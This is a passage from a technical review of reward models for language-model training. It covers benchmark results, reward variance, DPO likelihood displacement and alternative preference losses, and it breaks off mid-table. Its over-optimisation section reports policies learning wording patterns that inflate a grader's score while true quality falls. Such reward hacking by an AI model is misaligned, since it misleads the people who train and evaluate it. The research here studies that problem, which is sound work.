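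The models marked as scalar in these tables are ordinary reward models, and the others are generative judges, which write out a verdict or a rating. The RewardBench 2 results are from 2025, except for the last row, which comes from Xie and colleagues' test of one of their baselines, a small model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on 80,000 pairs.

| Model | Type | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Ties | Average of all six |
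|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters | Generative | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Malik and colleagues' best, 70 billion parameters | Scalar | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.3 | 76.1 |
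| Xie and colleagues' baseline (2026) | Scalar | 31.3 | 23.8 | 40.4 | 11.2 | 30.1 |

A moderately sized scalar model led the table, so scalar models can do well on fairly subtle errors. Gemini's advantage was in mathematics, where a judge can work through the problem before choosing. Newer judges may well do better than the 2025 ones. Some later papers, such as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), drop the Ties category, so their averages are not comparable with these. Without that category, LMUnit's average would fall from 82.1 to 80.5.

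Malik and colleagues tested each generative judge in two ways, asking it to pick the best of four responses or to rate each from 1 to 10, and reported the better result. When rating, the judges often gave several of the four responses the same number. A scalar model avoids exact ties but may separate two responses by a meaningless hundredth of a point.

The RM-Bench scores average all nine style comparisons. The launch leader from 2024 is there for history.

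| Model | Type | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024 launch) | Scalar | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Xie and colleagues' baseline (2026) | Scalar | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 82.7 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version (2026 table) | Generative | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 | 72.5 |
| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B (2026 table) | Generative | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
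| RIGHTDIFF-Qwen3-8B (2026) | Generative | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 | 76.1 |

RIGHTDIFF is a judge that lists the differences between two responses and decides which ones matter before it picks a winner. Chen and colleagues claim that it surpasses all open reward models, but they compared it with older scalar models and left out Skywork-Reward-V2, the leader on RewardBench 2. Even RIGHTDIFF does much worse on Code than on Safety.

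Xie and colleagues also report that their baseline scored 84.6% on Easy, 59.5% on Normal and 29.5% on Hard. If its Normal accuracy on Safety was near its Safety average of 82.7%, it averaged about 52% on Normal across the other three categories. The model barely detects errors even when the styles match, and its low Hard score shows that style also strongly affects its rewards. It averaged 50.8% on PPE's correctness questions, which is also close to guessing. Its 43.7% on the mathematics questions was below chance, so it may have rewarded some feature of the wrong answers. The scalar model Athene-RM-70B had the best mean accuracy in PPE's 2024 launch table, at 69%.

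### Score differences at small edit distances

None of these benchmarks reports how accuracy varies with the similarity of the two responses' wording. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which analyzes three kinds of grader at ByteDance. They generated five responses to each prompt, took the largest edit distance between any two of them, and sorted the prompts into ten bins by that distance. Then they measured how much each grader's scores differed within a bin.

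One grader, a generative judge, compared responses with verified answers for tasks such as mathematics and logic. Another judge graded creative writing and role play, which have no verified answers, by comparing each response with a sample that a Bradley–Terry reward model had picked as the best of several. The third kind of grader was a set of verifiers, such as a program that runs code and checks its output.

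The judge without a verified answer gave almost the same score to responses separated by small edit distances, and its score differences grew with distance. A judge with a verified answer produced much larger score differences at small distances, and the verifiers produced even larger ones. Shen and colleagues conclude that access to a correct answer makes a grader more sensitive to fine distinctions.

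However, the comparison changes both the task and the grader. Two short stories that differ by a few words are usually about equally good, so their scores should be close, but two solutions to an equation that differ by one digit can't both be correct. The judge without a verified answer may have been unable to detect small errors, or it may have graded tasks in which small changes rarely matter. Separating these explanations would require giving the same judge the same mathematics problems with and without the answer.

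None of the graders in this analysis is a Bradley–Terry model either. The result fits the idea that reward models miss small differences, but it can't show that the Bradley–Terry loss is the reason.

### How much to blame on the loss

A reward model may score the two `isPrime` programs alike because close pairs had too little influence on training. It may also do so because the backbone did not detect that `isPrime(n)` is always false, in which case reweighting the pairs would not help much. Both problems would lower benchmark accuracy in the same way.

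There is good evidence that missing knowledge or reasoning causes a large part of the failures. Chen and colleagues used three general-purpose language models as judges, without a score head trained on preference pairs. On RM-Bench's Code category, GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 54.4% and Llama-3.1-70B 47.5%. Language models can therefore fail to tell working code from broken code even when the Bradley–Terry loss isn't the cause. However, these figures average over all the style comparisons, so some of the failures may come from favoring certain styles.

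Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models on different backbones and datasets, all with the same Bradley–Terry loss. On one mixture of data, their best model built on Tulu 8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, scored 57.9% on Math, while their best model built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is known for its mathematics, scored 71.6%. The Qwen model also scored slightly higher than a model ten times its size built on Llama 70B. The gap between the two small models is about 14 points, nearly three standard errors with 183 questions.

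The Ties score also depended on the training data. With the same Qwen backbone, it was 62.4 after training on one dataset, 56.0 on another and 87.6 on both combined.

These results don't rule out the loss as a cause. A backbone that is good at mathematics probably places right and wrong solutions further apart, so it would bring both better knowledge and a stronger training signal. Isolating the effect of the loss requires changing it while keeping the backbone and data fixed. Xie and colleagues did this, and their modified loss raised Normal accuracy on RM-Bench from 59.5% to 60.7%, which left most of the failures in place.

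A sharper test would start before any reward training, by prompting the backbone language model to pick the correct program in each near-identical pair, showing the programs in both orders, and keeping only the pairs it reliably gets right. If a reward model built on that backbone still misranked many of those pairs, missing knowledge could not be the main explanation. A linear classifier trained on the frozen final-layer vectors could then show whether the difference between the programs is available to a score head. If the classifier succeeds where the reward model fails, the problem is in the reward training, and retraining on the same data with a different loss would show how much of the problem the loss can explain.

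## Effects on the language models trained with the loss

In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores several answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt. These answers tend to be similar, and they become more so as training narrows the policy's range. Shen and colleagues found that the entropy of the policy's responses, a measure of their variety, fell continuously during training. A reward model that can distinguish only clearly different answers therefore gives the policy less to learn from as training continues. Direct preference optimisation applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy's own probabilities, so training on a near-identical pair can make the chosen response less likely.

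### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over a policy's answers to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers. Suppose a policy writes the correct prime-factor program half the time and the faulty `isPrime(n)` version the other half. If their scores differ by d, the variance is d²/4. The reward model ranks the programs correctly whether d is 4 or 0.01, but the variance is 4 in the first case and 0.000025 in the second.

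Policy-gradient methods, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models, multiply the gradient of each answer's log-probability by the answer's score minus the mean score, then average over answers. If all answers score about the same, these differences are close to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the averaged gradient is at most the standard deviation of the scores times a quantity that depends only on the policy.

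In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that a small initial gradient does not grow quickly once training starts, because the higher derivatives are also small. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. This holds for true quality as well as for the reward model's own score. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of 160,000, so the minimum time is about 54 times as long at the smaller gap. The proof assumes exact gradients, very small steps and scores in a fixed range. The range must be fixed because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without improving the reward model.

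A real policy's answers also differ in length, layout and tone. These differences can make the total variance high even if almost none of it comes from the bug, and the policy then learns quickly about style rather than about the bug.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold reward model and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on preference pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The models differed in the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy's own answers, and the pairs for the remaining prompts came from UltraFeedback. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. The table shows three of the five trained models, with all rewards on a common scale.

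| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own pairs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's pairs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, a trained reward model worked better than ArmoRM, but the gold score levelled off sooner with the trained models and sometimes fell. After one epoch, the increase in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, and the negative one is partly due to the squeezed model, which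 Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but to raise the gold score slowly.

Training on the policy's own pairs doubled the variance and raised accuracy on the policy's answers by 7 points. Two answers from one policy are probably closer than two UltraFeedback responses, which usually come from different models. Close pairs may therefore be good training material for this purpose. But the experiment did not measure how close the pairs were, and the policy's own pairs also match its style and typical mistakes, which could explain the gain in accuracy.

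High reward variance does not guarantee quality either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score (65.4, compared with 90.9 for the highest) had the highest reward variance for every policy. Policies trained with it had the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but their gold scores did not increase to match.

The size of the gap between scores matters less for some other ways of using a reward model. Best-of-N selection, which Xie and colleagues used to test their modified loss, depends only on the order of the scores. GRPO, a popular policy-gradient method, takes each score's difference from the mean for answers to the same prompt and divides it by the standard deviation of those answers' scores. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the size of the update when all the scores are close together, but it magnifies errors in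 the scores by the same factor.

### Over-optimisation

A policy that learns quickly from wrong scores soon reaches over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a gold reward model to label the training data for smaller reward models, and then to grade the answers that scored well with those smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

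Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern at ByteDance with far larger policies. Adding five million prompts to an existing million brought no improvement, and test scores declined after about 3,500 steps. On about 90% of the new prompts, the grader rated the policy's answer above the reference answer. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the reference and contained wording patterns that inflated the score.

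How long test scores kept improving during training depended on the grader. They improved throughout when programs verified the answers, and for about 2,800 steps when a generative judge compared each answer with a verified one. They improved for about 2,100 steps when the grader was a Bradley–Terry reward model, or a judge that compared each answer with the one the reward model scored highest.

None of these experiments shows that near-identical pairs cause over-optimisation. Shen and colleagues come closest, because their judge without a verified answer was also the one that barely separated responses at small edit distances. But that judge was used on different tasks, and a judge without a verified answer is easier to fool for many other reasons. Hong and colleagues saw the gold score stall in a smaller experiment, but they did not sort the policy's answers by similarity.

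A reward model's errors may matter more as a policy's answers become closer in quality. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and that the policy's first answers have a quality variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25. Quality then accounts for 80% of the variance in scores. If the quality variance falls to 0.1 as the policy narrows and the error variance stays the same, quality accounts for only 29%, and rewarding the higher-scoring answer mostly rewards the error. However, the error would also shrink if the answers' representations became nearly identical, because the score head could no longer separate them. The danger would be greatest when answers are close in quality but still differ in style. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on the policy's closest answers throughout training would show whether that accuracy drops before the gold score does.

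### The same loss on the policy's own probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward, which gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for the prompt

where π is the policy and π_ref is the starting policy. The constant cancels in the reward gap, so the Bradley–Terry loss for a pair becomes

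L = −log σ( β ln [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β ln [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

The policy serves as an implicit reward model that scores a response by how much more likely it has become during training. The loss depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's score drops more.

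To see when that happens, let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A gradient step moves the parameters by κ(g_c − g_r), where κ is the learning rate times β times the error weight. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities then change by

Δ ln π(chosen) = κ(‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r)

Δ ln π(rejected) = κ(g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖²)

The difference between the two is κ‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative, so the gap widens as intended. But the chosen response loses probability whenever g_c · g_r exceeds ‖g_c‖². *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement.

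The condition is much easier to meet when the gradients point in nearly the same direction. The rejected response's gradient must be over 3.3 times as long as the chosen one's if the cosine between them is 0.3, but only about 1% longer if the cosine is 0.99. Longer responses tend to have longer gradients because every token contributes. Improbable tokens contribute more.

Suppose the two gradients of a near-identical pair point in the same direction, with length 10 for the chosen response and 10.5 for the rejected one. Training then lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 5κ and the rejected one's by 5.25κ. The gap widens by 0.25κ, but the chosen response's log-probability falls by 20 times that amount. If the lengths were swapped, both log-probabilities would rise. The similarity of the two responses therefore makes their shared movement large compared with the change in the gap,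 but it doesn't determine whether they rise or fall.

### One altered token

Arka Pal and colleagues proposed a variant of DPO called DPO-Positive in 2024. According to the summary of their work in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO can lose accuracy on data in which the two responses differ by only a small edit distance.

The `isPrime` pair illustrates how this could happen. Before the altered variable, the two programs have the same tokens in the same context, so their gradients cancel exactly. At the variable, the loss raises the probability of `j` and lowers that of `n`. Every later token is the same in both programs, but the contexts differ slightly, so the loss raises the token's probability after `j` and lowers it after `n`. Because the contexts are nearly identical, the two changes act on almost the same parameters.

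Suppose the policy gives `j` a probability of 0.9 and `n` a probability of 0.1. Twenty tokens follow, each with a probability of 0.9 in the correct program and 0.8 in the faulty one, and a single alternative to each token has the remaining probability. The upward push on each later token's logit (its score before the policy converts scores into probabilities) is one minus the token's probability, or 0.1, in the correct program. The downward push in the faulty program is 0.2. If the two contexts shared all their parameters, each later token would lose probability in both programs. The table gives the changes in log-probability for a small step, as multiples of the step size.

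| Part of the program | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Before the altered variable | 0 | 0 |
| The altered variable | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| The 20 tokens after it | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Total | −0.2 | −2.6 |

The policy now distinguishes the two programs better, but it has become less likely to write the correct one. The correct program would have become more likely if there had been only five later tokens, or if the policy had assigned the later tokens the same probability in both programs.

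DPO-Positive adds a term to the loss to keep the chosen response's log-likelihood high. The simplest such remedy adds −ln π(chosen), multiplied by a weight, to the DPO loss. In the example with gradients of length 10 and 10.5, a weight just large enough to stop the chosen response's log-likelihood from falling also keeps the rejected response's from falling, so the gap between them stops widening. When the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, no remedy can widen the gap without lowering the chosen response's log-likelihood. If the directions differ slightly, the remedy leaves the part of the update that changes only the rejected response's log-likelihood, so the gap can still grow, though more slowly than with ordinary DPO.

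### Where the lost probability goes

If both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the chosen response's probability. They consider it benign when the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

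They demonstrated it by training on a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, and variants of "No" |
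| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of "Sure" |

Displacement also occurred when the chosen and rejected answers were opposites, such as Yes and No, but the probability then moved to other spellings of "Yes". When the two answers were similar, it moved to answers with the opposite meaning.

The explanation lies in the vectors that a language model's last layer uses to represent each possible next token. Suppose one coordinate of these vectors measures how affirmative a word is, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". If "No" and "Never" are otherwise alike, their vectors differ only by +1 on this coordinate, so training the policy to prefer "No" shifts the backbone's output towards affirmation. Each word's logit then changes in proportion to its value on the coordinate.

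| Word | Probability before | Probability after a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| No | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Yes | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The loss has fallen because "No" is eight times as likely as "Never", up from three. But "Yes" has gained the most probability, because it lies further than "No" in the direction from "Never" to "No".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H_c be the sum of the final-layer vectors from which the policy predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_r the corresponding sum for the rejected one. Then

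CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

This is the condition from the gradient calculation, with these sums replacing the gradients. A higher score predicts a larger drop for the chosen response. The derivation treats the backbone's vectors as free parameters and assigns a value of one to a set of coefficients that are mostly positive in practice.

The CHES score, which is not a measure of distance, is 0 for two identical responses and ‖H_c‖² when the rejected response's sum points the same way as H_c and is twice as long. Nearly all inner products between these vectors are positive in current models, so the score tends to be highest when the rejected response is longer.

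To test CHES, Razin and colleagues trained policies on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, chosen at five levels of similarity. The higher a subset's CHES, the more probability its chosen responses lost, without exception. When they sorted the pairs by edit distance instead, or by the inner product of the two last vectors, the chosen responses gained probability in almost every subset. This is evidence against edit distance as a general predictor, but weaker evidence about one-letter changes, because the responses in even the closest UltraFeedback pairs usually come from two different models and may differ in most of their words. The inner product also differs from the representation distance, since it also depends on how long the vectors are.

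### Training a model to refuse

In a safety-training experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO made two chat models refuse unsafe requests less often, although it was meant to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in a collection called SORRY-Bench, with refusals preferred over compliance. The models already refused most of these requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a small reward model picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

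A length-corrected version of CHES gave higher scores to pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers than to pairs with one of each. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a term for the chosen response's log-probability also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

It isn't clear how much of this harm comes from similar representations. Two refusals are also nearly tied in quality for this training, and the choice between them gives no information about whether to refuse. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results. The filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, so it selected informative labels as well as dissimilar responses. An experiment with pairs like the `isPrime` programs, which are close in representation but far apart in quality, would separate the effect of similar representations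 from the effect of near-ties in quality.

### Large quality differences at small distances

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, recommend pairs that are close together, which seems to contradict the refusal experiment. They reason that two responses usually differ in many irrelevant ways, and that a policy learns the irrelevant differences along with the useful ones. Their distance-calibrated reward margin measures how much of the difference is useful:

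DCRM = (σ(m) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here m is a reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, e is the edit distance between the two responses in tokens, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the starting policy. The value is high only when m is large and both e and p are small.

Huang and Goyal used ArmoRM for the margin and trained policies with DPO on several versions of the same 60,000 prompts. The table shows Llama 3.2 1B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

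| Training pairs | Average edit distance | Average margin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 14.2% |
| The policy's own answers, largest margin of five | 434 | 0.042 | 22.8% |
| The policy's own answers, highest DCRM | 356 | 0.036 | 24.8% |
| One answer from Gemma and one from Mistral, labelled by ArmoRM | 542 | 0.020 | 20.0% |
| The same pairs, with Gemma's answer always chosen | 542 | 0.010 | 10.3% |
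| Gemma and Mistral, highest DCRM | 374 | 0.032 | 24.5% |

The fourth and fifth rows use the same responses and differ only in the labels, so distance can't explain the 10-point difference between them. When Gemma's answer always wins, the policy learns what sets Gemma apart from Mistral, including its greater use of emojis. The improvement in the last row also comes partly from a larger pool, because DCRM selected from several answers per model and the earlier version had only one.

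Over a wider range of datasets, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, slightly stronger than edit distance (−0.51), probability difference (−0.55) or margin (0.43) alone. For Llama 2 7B trained on its own answers, however, selecting by DCRM was hardly better than selecting by margin (both 22.4%).

The contradiction is mostly only apparent, because the pairs that DCRM selects are not near-identical. Selecting by DCRM reduced the average edit distance from 434 tokens to 356. The margin in the formula also excludes pairs like two equally good refusals. Closeness was useful only in combination with a clear difference in quality. When Huang and Goyal removed the margin and selected the closest pairs regardless of quality, the win rate of Llama 2 fell from 22.4% to 14.8%, not far above the starting policy's 12.6%. The studies also measure different things, because a policy's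 win rate can rise while its chosen responses become less likely, if the probability goes to responses that are just as good.

The formula has its own weakness on near-identical pairs. If the reward model scores the correct `isPrime` program above the buggy one, the pair gets a very high DCRM because its edit distance is about 1. But a correct program and a copy with a renamed variable would also get a high DCRM if the reward model scored one slightly above the other. With an edit distance of 1 and equal probabilities, a meaningless margin of 0.001 gives about eight times the DCRM calculated from the averages for Llama 2's own answers (a margin of 0.028, an edit distance of 427 and a probability difference of 32). The selection therefore depends most on the reward model's scores where they are least reliable. For code, test results would be a safer source of the margin.

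### Why implicit reward models transfer poorly to new wording

A policy trained with DPO can also score responses, so researchers can compare it with a reward model that has a score head. In their 2025 study of implicit reward models, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same six language models, using the same data and loss. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test | Score head | Implicit |
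|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same test pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This counts against an earlier explanation, that such a model has a harder job because it must learn to do both. They tested the explanation on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, where a solution is much easier to check than to find. The implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with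 98.0% for the model with a score head, but it could not produce a single valid route. They also proved that an implicit reward model can rank all responses correctly while its chance of writing a correct one rises by no more than a constant factor.

Their explanation starts from how training on one pair changes the scores of other responses. With a score head, raising the score of a chosen response usually raises the score of a paraphrase too, because their final-layer vectors are similar. An implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens, and tokens that could fill the same place compete for probability, so raising the probability of "agree" can lower that of "concur", even though the two words mean nearly the same thing.

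The effect is easiest to prove for one-token responses. If training changes only the last layer, the loss changes only the output weights of the chosen and rejected tokens. The gap between two tokens that never occurred in training therefore stays at zero, and the model's accuracy on them stays at 50% however long it trains. A model with a score head can still rank them correctly if their vectors are well arranged.

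In the experiment with agreeing and disagreeing answers, models with a score head ranked all paraphrases correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. The implicit models had learned the original answers perfectly, but the same training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. Razin and colleagues also ruled out two other differences between the designs as explanations: using vectors from the middle of a response and dividing by the starting policy's probabilities.

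The models with a score head also separated responses by larger gaps relative to the spread of their scores (1.01 versus 0.81 on new UltraFeedback pairs). Given the earlier result on reward variance, language models should learn faster from them in reinforcement learning.

Sensitivity to individual tokens might help with a pair like the `isPrime` programs. An implicit reward model compares the probabilities of `j` and `n` directly, while a score head depends on how much of that difference the last token's vector retains. The implicit models' 10-point lead on mathematics and code after training on UltraFeedback would fit this idea. But that lead is an average over three test sets in which only some pairs are near-identical, and Razin and colleagues leave explaining it to future work. The lead also disappeared when the models were trained on RewardMATH, so an implicit reward model is not a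 dependable way to catch small errors.

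## Changing the loss

The most direct remedy for the weak signal from close pairs is to change the loss. If a loss depends on a pair only through its reward gap d, its gradient is the slope of the loss at d times ∇_θ d. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, the size of that slope is the error weight, 1 − σ(d). Margins, soft labels and tie outcomes replace the error weight with another function of the gap, but the gradient still depends on the representation distance through ∇_θ d. Xie and colleagues' NormBT loss adds a factor that counteracts the effect of that distance.

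### Margins and scaled losses

Annotators often record how much better the chosen response is, as well as which one they prefer. For its Llama 2 models, Meta used this information by subtracting a margin m from the gap:

L = −log σ(d − m)

With a margin m, the error weight becomes 1 − σ(d − m). *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) lists one set of margins that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the model scores a pair as a tie, a margin of 3 raises the error weight from 0.5 to 0.95, and even an infinite margin would only double it to 1. Doubling the weight does little for the close pair in the earlier example, whose gap grew a hundred times more slowly than the far pair's.

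Margins have a larger effect once a pair has a wide gap, because a margin of 3 then multiplies the error weight by about 20. An easy pair rated "significantly better" therefore influences training for longer. If the easy pair has a distance of 5 and a close pair has a distance of 0.5, the easy pair's gradient exceeds that of the close pair, tied and with no margin, until the easy pair's gap reaches 5.9, compared with 2.9 under the ordinary loss. A margin of 0 gives the ordinary loss, so the gap can keep growing on "negligibly better" pairs too.

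Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3, reporting that it helped less as the amount of data grew.

Another way to use the strength of a preference is to multiply the loss by it:

L = −m log σ(d)

This scales the error weight by m. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this scaled loss and compared it with the ordinary and margin losses. Three to five annotators judged each pair as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" (m = 1, 2 or 3), without the option of a tie. The researchers removed as unreliable the 22% of pairs for which the annotators' combined preference was zero and trained on 6,766 pairs, so the comparison covers few near-ties.

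Wang and colleagues expect the scaled loss to cope better with annotation errors, since slight preferences are more often mislabelled and get the smallest weight. They also criticise the margin loss because it is still 2.13 for a pair with a gap of 1 and a margin of 3, although the model ranks the pair correctly. They worry that such a high loss could push the model away from a correct prediction, but a gradient step there widens the gap in the right direction. The actual drawback is that the pair keeps an error weight of 0.88 despite being ranked correctly.

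The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning category for these models and for those of Xie and colleagues, who used rating differences in Unified-Feedback as m.

| Training data and backbone | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, gemma-2b-it | 75.4% | 73.0% | 78.1% |
| Unified-Feedback, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 71.7% | 70.0% | 72.8% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 97.9% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
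| The same, starting from a model trained to predict ratings | 95.4% | 95.8% | 96.7% |

The margin lowered accuracy in three of the four comparisons, and the scaled loss raised it in three. Wang and colleagues reported the best of several checkpoints from each 70-billion-parameter run, chosen by RewardBench score, so differences of a point or two may not mean much. Their scaled loss beat the ordinary one by about a point on the benchmark as a whole, from either starting point. When they built the same changes into direct preference optimisation, the policies' length-corrected win rates were 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points.

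Neither loss gives more weight to close pairs than to distant ones. A careful annotator would rate the chosen response "much better" both in the pair of `isPrime` programs and in a pair made up of a refusal and a compliant answer. Scaling then triples both gradients, so their ratio stays the same.

### Soft labels and label smoothing

A soft label states a probability p that the chosen response is really the better one. The loss is

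L = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

and its slope is σ(d) − p. The error weight therefore becomes p − σ(d), which is zero when d = ln(p / (1 − p)). Beyond that gap, training pulls the scores back together. In one scheme that Afsharrad and colleagues describe, p is 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65, depending on the stated strength, so the gaps settle at about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

Label smoothing uses the same p for every pair. With p = 0.9, as in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, every gap settles at about 2.2. They say smoothing weakens all updates uniformly and so hurts close pairs, whose updates are already small. That is accurate only for gaps below 2.2. A tied close pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but an easy pair's weight falls almost to zero as its gap approaches 2.2. If the close pair's distance is 0.5 and the easy pair's is 5, the easy pair's gradient drops below the close pair's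 when the easy pair's gap reaches 1.8, compared with 2.9 without smoothing. Smoothing should therefore shift some influence towards close pairs.

Smoothing lowered Reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 72.3% for gemma-2b-it, the largest drop of any category, but raised it from 71.7% to 72.5% for the Llama model. The average over all four categories fell for both models.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that practitioners choose such margins, multipliers and probabilities by hand, without a model of how people give ratings. They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Learned thresholds divide the range of possible gaps into intervals, one for each rating, including "about equal". If a rating's interval runs from a to b, its probability is

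P(rating) = σ(d − a) − σ(d − b)

and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. The slope of the loss is σ(d − a) + σ(d − b) − 1, which is zero at the midpoint of the interval. A "slightly better" pair with thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 therefore settles at a gap of 1. Only the strongest rating has no upper threshold, so only its gaps can keep growing.

This method gives a small stated preference a small gap, which Meta's margin does only partly. It also makes accurate labels more important. If an annotator half notices the bug in the `isPrime` program and marks the correct program "slightly better", the loss keeps the gap small when it should be large. Afsharrad and colleagues report that their models predict the rating of a new pair to within one level about 85% of the time, and match or exceed models trained with the hand-set losses on benchmarks. They also prove that the learned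 thresholds need regularisation, because once every training pair falls in the right interval, scores and thresholds can grow together without limit, much as scores can under the ordinary loss.

### A margin from the model's own probabilities

Instead of asking annotators for a margin, one can calculate it. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, do this for reward models that judge how well a chatbot plays a fictional character. Their reward model keeps its language-model layer, and the margin is the difference between the log-probabilities that this layer assigns to the two responses:

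M = ln π(chosen) − ln π(rejected)

The loss is −log σ(d − M), plus a small text loss that preserves the model's ability to write. Training has to hold M fixed, because otherwise it could also lower the loss by making the chosen response less likely.

With the token probabilities from the earlier one-letter example, M is about 4.6 for the `isPrime` pair, which raises the error weight at a gap of zero from 0.5 to 0.99. If the language model gives both programs about the same probability, M is close to zero and the loss is nearly the ordinary one. If it gives the faulty program a higher probability, M is negative and the correction is weaker than under the ordinary loss. The margin therefore helps most when the backbone already gives the right answer a higher probability.

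Fang and colleagues trained a backbone with seven billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of two qualities. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with human labels.

| Loss | Consistency with the character: seen, new characters | Attractiveness: seen, new characters |
|---|---|---|
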